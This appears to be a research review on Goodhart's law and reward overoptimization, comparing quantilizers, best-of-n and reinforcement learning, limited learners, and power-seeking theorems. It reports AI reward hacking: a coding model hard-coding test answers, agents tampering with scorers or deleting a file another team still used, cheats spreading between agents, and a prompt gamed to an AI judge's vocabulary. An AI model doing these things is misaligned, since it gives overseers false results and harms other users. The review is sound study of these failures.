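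Best-of-n has a similar limit. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so it becomes at most n times as likely. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a 1% quantilizer. Limiting KL gives a much weaker guarantee. If human traders crash the market with one action in a million, best-of-100 will do so at most once in 10,000 times, but another policy with the same KL of 3.62 nats could crash it 31% of the time. The KL penalty fails in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed case for the same reason, because a policy can make a rare action far more likely while its KL stays small.

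The quantilizer's guarantee depends on γ. Suppose γ came from a program that generates trading plans, and one plan in 200 would crash the market. If those plans were all in the top 1% by proxy score, a 1% quantilizer would pick a plan that crashes the market half the time. This is within the guarantee, which only limits the probability of a crash to 100 times its probability under γ.

The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. If each trade has a one in 10,000 risk of causing a crash, 10,000 independent trades have a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with 1% for the human traders. If harm requires a particular combination of ten actions, quantilizing each action at 1% can multiply its probability by up to 100¹⁰. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

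The choice of q is a compromise, because a large q keeps mediocre actions and a small one weakens the guarantee. *When to use quantilization* recommends the method when some fairly common actions do much better than imitating the demonstrator, and imitation otherwise.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how two optimizers differ in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized language models against the proxies with best-of-n or reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

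$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and β is not a temperature. Both curves rise and then fall. The gold reward returns to its starting value at four times the KL of its peak under best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trying several rather than deriving them from a theory. But the best-of-n curve, which they chose using values of n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

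Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial model, so its KL grows only about as fast as ln n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that increase may be unrelated to reward, since a model could move far in KL by changing its style without changing the proxy or gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the strength of optimizers.

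The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning still had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, and later reached a higher peak in gold reward. Proxy score is thus a better common measure in these experiments, but it doesn't fully determine the result.

### How much KL the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the best KL limit depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A share p of the answers suits any given prompt, and the data consist of C comparisons between pairs of answers. People choose the pairs without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. For every policy with an expected KL of at most K,

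$$\text{expected gain in true reward}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pC)\}}$$

The limit from K follows from an inequality relating KL to averages, which implies that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing over t gives a limit of σ√(2K). A softened maximizer achieves exactly this gain when it can see the true rewards and they are normally distributed. The limit from C follows from counting the answers in the comparisons. There are at most 2C, of which about 2pC suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the others. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected amount by which the best of about 2pC normal draws exceeds the mean.

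Suppose one answer in 1,000 suits a prompt and there are 300,000 comparisons. The gain is at most 3.6 standard deviations, and increasing KL beyond 6.4 nats does not raise this limit. Ten times as much data raises it only to 4.2 standard deviations.

The theorem covers every way of learning from the comparisons, but it explains only why the gain stops growing, not why true reward falls. To show that policies can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the data. Optimizing that proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward, so a fall requires a proxy that makes worse use of the data.

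A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (C) and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels and best-of-n, a linear function of √(ln C) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln C, 80% for √C and 57% for C. Returns from more data clearly diminish quickly, but √(ln C) and ln C fit this proxy almost equally well. With noisy labels, ln C fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies, √(ln C) had a clearer advantage.

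Aouad and colleagues got similar results with best-of-n and a softened maximizer, and they present this as robustness to the optimization method. But both methods only reweight a fixed set of 8,192 answers per prompt. Neither trains a policy, so the experiments don't test the difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning that Gao and colleagues found.

### Three optimizers on the same proxies

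*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three kinds of optimizer in an example with five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −1 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
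| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2 |

The first optimizer is best-of-n, with n up to 4,096. The second is a softened maximizer with a temperature as low as 0.05, used as a simple stand-in for training. The third is bounded conditioning, a stand-in for changes to a prompt. It can only raise or lower the probability of outputs with a high feature value, and only up to a fixed limit. Wahi does not claim that real training or prompts work this way.

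The average true reward starts at 0.31. Wahi reports the final values for proxy A and the final value of bounded conditioning for proxy B. The other figures follow from the same distributions.

| Optimizer | Proxy A, stopped at a proxy score of 0.79 | Proxy A, full strength | Proxy B, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Softened maximizer | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Bounded conditioning | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

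With proxy A at full strength, bounded conditioning looks by far the safest because it can't concentrate on e alone, the rare output that proxy A overrates most. Best-of-n almost always chooses e. With proxy B, the worst error is on the most common output, a, which bounded conditioning can easily favour. True reward then falls to 0.04, well below its starting value and below the softened maximizer's result.

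The middle column shows that proxy A's final ranking depends largely on how far each method optimizes. Bounded conditioning can reach a proxy score of at most 0.79, which best-of-n reaches with only nine candidates. At that score, all three methods have a KL of about 1.2 nats, and bounded conditioning has the lowest true reward. Comparing the methods at equal strength reverses the ranking obtained by running each to its limit.

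Proxy B is also easier to reject before optimization. Under the starting distribution, its correlation with the true reward is −0.43, while proxy A's is 0.93. A check of ordinary outputs would therefore expose proxy B but make proxy A look excellent.

Wahi also shows that an optimizer can move further in KL without becoming more exposed to a proxy's errors. Suppose three equally likely outputs are all worthless, and the proxy wrongly gives one of them a score of 1. An optimizer that can only make that output less likely may reach a KL of 0.28 without raising the average error above its initial 0.33. One that can make it slightly more likely raises the error to 0.40 with a KL of only 0.013.

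Edit length is no better as a measure of a prompt's effect. In one deployed system that Wahi describes, a prompt change that copied an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the system's pass rate with that judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

### How the learner gets into the theorem

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, the options are trained models, and the reference distribution is the distribution of models that a training process produces. The paper acknowledges that this distribution depends on the optimization algorithm, its starting point and stopping rule, and the model's architecture. It then applies the threshold theorems.

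The learner doesn't appear in these theorems, but their results can still depend on which learner supplied the distribution. In the tutoring example, suppose someone keeps only the schools with marks of 8. Average learning among them is 5.5 under the original distribution, 7.2 after the first learner and 3.8 after the second. The proxy, goal and threshold are the same in all three cases.

The threshold model also fits training many models and keeping the best more closely than it fits training a single model for longer. Longer training may produce models that shorter training almost never does, so applying the theorems to longer training requires facts about the learner.

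Some results hold regardless of how the optimizer reaches its final distribution. The quantilizer's limit on harm, for example, applies to any process that never multiplies a probability under γ by more than 1/q. Best-of-n automatically limits this multiplier, but reinforcement learning doesn't, so a developer would have to establish a limit for each trained policy.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. It argues that the proxy leaves many things people value unconstrained, and that nobody can measure the tail of the discrepancy or locate the point where the true goal starts to fall. It considers the harmful regime a plausible default. This is a good argument for caution, but not knowing the tail is not evidence that it is heavy, and a different training process could produce a different tail.

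A limit on optimization must also specify which quantity it restricts. The paper suggests stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity, but neither restricts the same quantity as a limit on KL or on n. There is also little evidence that restricting capacity helps. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

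## Whether theorems about perfect maximizers apply to limited learners

A learner that stops early, explores too little or gets stuck does not satisfy the argmax assumption. That assumption combines three claims about the optimizer, and a real learner may satisfy one without the others:

- Reach: from its starting point, the learner can get to the option with the highest proxy value.
- Exactness: it ends on that option, not just on one that scores almost as well.
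- Path independence: its starting point and its route have no effect on the result.

If only one option has the highest score and the learner always ends on it, the final choice does not depend on the path the learner took. This path independence has to be established separately when several options tie for the highest score or the learner stops before reaching it.

Learners can fall short of the best-scoring policy for years without anyone noticing. Many researchers have used Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, as a test. Skalse and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which a learner discovered cartwheeling, which beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Until then, a theorem about the best-scoring policy would have been a poor guide to what learners did in Half-Cheetah.

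### Which results need the maximum

| Result | What it assumes about the optimizer | What remains if the optimizer falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Hackability (Skalse and colleagues) | Nothing | All of it |
| Worst-case regret with corrupt rewards (Everitt and colleagues) | Nothing | All of it |
| Guaranteed change in true reward (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Nothing, but the bound depends on the distance from the base policy | All of it |
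| Threshold theorems (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) | Options that pass keep their reference proportions | All of it, unless the search changes those proportions |
| Optimizer's curse (Smith and Winkler) | The chosen option scores at least as high as the truly best one | If it scores up to δ lower, average disappointment is at least −δ |
| Rise and fall of true reward (Karwowski and colleagues) | Steepest ascent | The rule for stopping early still prevents losses if the bound on the angle is correct |
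| Loss from incomplete objectives (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | The proxy approaches its highest feasible value | A limit on the goal that weakens as the shortfall grows |
| Information bound (Marklund and colleagues) | The agent finds the exact maximum | Depends on whether the agent chooses among outcomes or policies |

The hackability theorem doesn't depend on any of the three claims, but it proves only that some harmful change would raise the proxy. Theorems that predict where an optimizer ends up require more assumptions.

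Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot converges to a feasible state with the highest possible proxy score, but their theorems hold for any continuous path it takes to get there. The proof of their Theorem 2 also applies to a robot that stops before reaching that maximum. If the robot's proxy score is higher than that of every feasible state with at least a given level of true utility, then its true utility must be below that level.

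How close it must get depends on the case. In Neth's example, someone values happiness and beauty equally but maximizes only happiness, which can't exceed 4.322. If the floor on beauty is very low, the best goal value still possible depends on how far happiness is from that maximum:

| Shortfall in happiness | Highest possible goal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | −1.9 |
| 0.0001 | −5.2 |
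| 0.000001 | −11.8 |

A slightly imperfect optimizer is certain to cause some loss, but not necessarily an enormous one. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, the goal starts at 4, and a robot within 0.01 of the maximum has certainly done harm. But each tenfold reduction in the shortfall lowers the highest possible value of the goal by only 3.3. With a floor of −100, a perfect maximizer ends at about −95.7, and a learner would have to come within about 10⁻³¹ of the maximum before the proof guaranteed a loss of that size.

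Marklund and colleagues state their information bound for an agent that knows the environment and maximizes the proxy exactly. However, their proof for a toy case with a million labels doesn't require exact maximization. It adds up the information in the agent's picks for all the labels, and the total would be the same if the agent always picked the tenth-ranked attainable outcome instead of the top one. That agent would still need a proxy with 2.3 million bits of information to reach a value of 0.5.

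The proof requires the agent to choose an outcome using only the proxy and its knowledge of what is attainable. An agent that presses buttons at random on the button panel doesn't do this, and it scores 0.9, while an agent that picked an attainable colour at random would score only 0.09. Being a poor optimizer therefore helps only if the agent's default behaviour is good. The theorem on limited optimization also relies on good default behaviour, since it starts from the best uninformed policies.

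### A small increase in search

Suppose a program uses a simulator to choose the pressure setting for a factory boiler. The simulator predicts output, which is the proxy, but not damage to the boiler. The true goal depends on both.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy M | 4 | 7 | 9.9 | 9 | 9.95 | 10 |
| Goal G | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | −20 | −100 |

The program starts at setting 1 and repeatedly moves to the best-scoring setting within one step. It stops at setting 3, where the true value is 5, because output dips at setting 4. If the program can look two steps ahead, it jumps over the dip to setting 5 and then moves to setting 6, where the boiler bursts and the true value is −100.

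The one-step program reaches 99% of the highest proxy value, yet its result has nothing in common with the perfect maximizer's. Someone who predicted its behaviour from the maximum would wrongly expect a disaster. But doubling the search distance after testing the program would cause a disaster that the tests did not reveal.

A near-optimal learner can also do worse than a perfect maximizer. If settings 3 and 6 exchange their true values, the perfect maximizer gets 5 and the one-step program gets −100. A proof that maximizing the proxy is safe would then not show that a learner that maximizes it slightly less well is safe.

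The result also depends on the starting point. In the original example, the one-step program ends at setting 3 half the time and at setting 6 half the time if it starts at a random setting. If it makes three random starts and keeps the result with the highest proxy value, it picks setting 6 with probability 87.5%, and with ten starts the probability rises to 99.9%.

A guarantee for near-optimal learners requires a further assumption about the options. If the proxy and the goal never differ by more than ε, a learner within δ of the highest proxy value falls at most 2ε + δ short of the highest achievable goal value. For the boiler, ε is 110, so this guarantee is useless. Harm is certain for a near-optimal learner only if every option that scores within δ of the maximum is bad, as in Neth's example with a shortfall of 0.01. Considering only high-scoring policies doesn't rule out hackability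 either, by Corollary 2.

### Reward as a training signal

A trained agent may not be trying to maximize the proxy. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alexander Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents.

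Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led it to the bin, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. When the robot later learns how the button works, it will not have been rewarded for thinking about the button. If it now cares about putting rubbish away, it also has a reason not to press the button, because that would train it to care about something else.

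Some theorems prove that a learning algorithm converges to the best policy for its reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimate of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back to the states that lead there. A large enough reward in any state therefore eventually affects choices in all the others. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real people can avoid trying the drug, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the convergence theorems don't apply to such learners "even in spirit". The objection is that these learners don't reach the maximum, because they never get the experience that would lead them to it.

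Turner argues that training can select agents for high reward without producing agents that aim for it, just as evolution selected for the number of surviving descendants but people don't generally aim to maximize that number. Selection for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training selects equally strongly for agents that pursue reward, the goal or red objects.

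The argument is a good reason not to treat the reward function as a description of a trained agent's goals. It particularly weakens predictions that agents will tamper with their own reward. It is much weaker evidence against Goodhart's law, which requires only that training strengthen behaviour that scores well but serves the intended goal badly. For example, a coding model that writes the expected test answers directly into its program has hacked its reward, whether or not reward is its goal.

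Turner later limited the essay's claims to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns without learning a model of the environment. This leaves the question open, because a policy trained this way might still learn to plan internally. Turner also acknowledges that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking, since such thinking helps with every task while most skills help with only a few. The essay argues from how the training works and reports no experiments.

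### Errors that help a learner

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze how errors in the proxy affect policy gradient training. Their model has one prompt and finitely many possible outputs. Each output y has a weight w(y), and its probability π(y) is proportional to e^(w(y)). In the simplest case, where training on one output doesn't directly change the weights of others, the weights change at the rate

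$$\frac{d\,w(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\bigl(M(y)-\bar M\bigr)$$

Here M̄ is the current average proxy reward. An output gains weight only if it scores above that average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

For example, suppose a model gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 20% of the time, and one of many bad answers the rest of the time. The rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.62. The best answer gains weight at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre one at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The best answer therefore becomes less likely at first, even though its weight grows. Once the mediocre answer is nearly certain, learning almost stops, because nearly every output scores close to the average.

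Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1. The average reward falls to −0.98, the mediocre answer begins to lose weight, and the best answer gains weight at a rate of 0.020. The error helps the learner but makes no difference to a perfect maximizer, which would choose the best answer with either reward.

The error also makes the proxy hackable. A policy that gives the best answer 2% of the time and a bad one otherwise now gets a higher proxy reward than a policy that always gives the mediocre answer, although its true reward is far lower. A proxy can therefore be hackable because of an error that improves training.

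Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily large if the best output starts out rare enough. Their lower bound on the time needed to escape the mediocre output grows as p^(−14/13), where p is the best output's starting probability. Their upper bound on the time needed without that obstacle grows as 1/p. Ignoring constants, the ratio of these bounds reaches 10 only when p is about 10⁻¹³, so the proof alone doesn't show that training takes many times longer in ordinary cases. In their simulations, though, the policy stalled near the mediocre output, and the delay was longer when the best output was rarer.

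The same mechanism can make an apparently minor error in the proxy harmful. If the proxy gives a mediocre score to a common but bad output, training can stall on that output, even though the best output still scores highest.

Other errors do little harm. An output that scores below the starting average usually loses probability anyway, so its exact score hardly matters. An error on a sufficiently rare output also has almost no effect over a limited period of training, whereas best-of-n sampling will pick a rare, overrated output if n is large enough. But the longer the training, the rarer the output must be for this guarantee to hold. If the vectors that represent the outputs have length 1, each additional unit of training time lowers the maximum starting probability by a factor of about 22,000.

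The theory assumes exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a neural network, but Shang and colleagues also tested it on language models. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each instruction, and the other gave credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, half credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. Some pairs of instructions showed the opposite result.

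They also adapted the usual accuracy score for reward models to the language model being trained, by ignoring mistakes about answers that score below its current average. Across 13 reward models, the modified score usually predicted training results better than the original, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### Replacing optimality with retargetability

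A 2021 paper by Turner and others showed that, in certain environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that seek power, in the sense of staying alive and keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that agents are optimal with a weaker condition.

They illustrate it with the game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, so a perfect maximizer survives in the other four.

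The same is true of an agent that always chooses the second-best outcome, since death ranks second in only two of the six orders. Both agents only have to respond when someone changes which outcome has which utility; they don't have to be good at maximizing.

Let A be the set containing only death, and let B contain the two other outcomes. Write f(A | θ) for how strongly the decision-maker favours A when its settings, such as its utilities, are θ. The decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement φ of the settings always reverses a preference for A:

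$$f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\;f(A\mid\phi\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\theta)$$

Suppose n different rearrangements each turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B, and never produce the same new setting twice. Then among all rearrangements of any given setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The proof is only a counting argument, so it applies to planners and to some learners that find the best option by trial and error, but not to a player that always goes left.

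This removes exactness, but part of reach remains. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with hard-to-find rewards. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room. Changing the rewards in other rooms can't affect what it learns, so it isn't retargetable towards them. A learner that explores better can be retargetable. Suppose it knows how to get a key in the first room and a sword in another, and it stays in the first room because the key is worth more. Swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that more capable learning methods will tend to be more retargetable for this reason.

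The result also depends on what the rearrangements change. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first actions, and only climbing down the ladder avoids death. A decision-maker that is retargetable over outcomes will usually climb down, because the player can reach more outcomes by surviving. A decision-maker that is retargetable over first actions will usually choose one of the other four, and the player will die.

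Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is the best available example of a theorem about perfect maximizers that also holds for weaker optimizers. However, it isn't about proxies, and it counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, even though designers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and Tadepalli say it doesn't prove that people will build power-seeking AI. They conjecture that if a learner's behaviour approaches that of a retargetable decision-maker, the same tendency to seek power will appear after a finite amount of training, but they don't estimate how much.

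### What changes as learners improve

Early experiments showed that more capable learners could behave very differently from weaker ones. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking in five of them. In some cases, the proxy and true rewards rose together until the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The same thing happens in the boiler program when its search distance increases from one step to two. These older systems show that such collapses can happen, but not how common they are in current models.

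In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for studying how a model's behaviour changes during reinforcement learning. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it across different training pipelines and models.

Measurements of this kind could help test Turner's concern about broad training. For example, if a model makes 1,000 training attempts spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in at most 100 attempts. With 100 environments, the limit is 10. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000 attempts in both cases. Researchers don't need to assume that any model is a perfect maximizer to study which of the two behaviors spreads.

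### How often current models cheat

Whether a proxy allows hacking doesn't determine how often a model will hack it. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over the same 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

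OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Every model faced the same scenarios, so the opportunities alone can't explain the differences. GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the strongest models available, so greater capability doesn't necessarily mean more cheating.

The rate isn't a fixed property of a model either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a new problem with no record of other agents' work, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. So even a rate as low as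 0.8% might rise once agents can see each other's work.

These measurements are consistent with the hackability theorem, which doesn't predict how often hacking occurs. They weaken only the inference that a hackable proxy will usually lead to hacking. They also don't test the theorems about perfect maximizers, because nobody has shown that any of these models finds the highest-scoring behaviour in the scenarios.

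### What a theorem about limited learners would need

To predict how a limited learner will behave, a theorem would have to replace the argmax assumption with more specific information:

- The starting policy, including habits from earlier training.
- Which options the learner can discover with a given amount of data and computation.
- How an update changes the probabilities of common, rare and mediocre options.
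- Where the proxy's errors lie among the options that the learner is likely to try.
- The range of tasks in training, and how the conditions of use differ from it.

The conclusion should also give the probability or size of a loss, since the possibility of hacking leaves its frequency open.

The boiler example is small enough to provide all of this. With the same proxy and goal throughout, the probability that the program bursts the boiler depends on where it starts and how it searches. If it starts at a random setting, moves one step at a time and keeps the best of n runs, the probability is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. If it always starts at setting 1, the probability is zero, but it rises to one if the program can look two steps ahead.

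A theorem this specific applies only to learners that search in the way it assumes. A more general approach is to assume a property that developers can check in many kinds of learner, as the limit on harm from quantilizers does. Shang and colleagues' result about rare outputs is narrower, but the amount of training it covers is explicit.

A theorem can also assume a level of performance. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a theorem of this kind by Richens and colleagues. It shows that an agent must contain a model of how its environment responds to its actions if it can observe the whole environment, doesn't act at random, and performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of tasks with several steps. The theorem applies however the agent learned, and the agent doesn't have to be optimal.

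A similar theorem about Goodhart's law would have to link good performance on the proxy to a loss in the true goal. A high score alone doesn't imply such a loss. In the boiler example, setting 3 scores 9.9 and has a true value of 5, while setting 6 scores 10 and has a true value of −100. Richens and colleagues' condition covers many tasks, and a theorem about proxies might likewise need to cover a learner's performance with many proxies. That would bring it close to retargetability, which also depends on how a learner responds when its rewards change.
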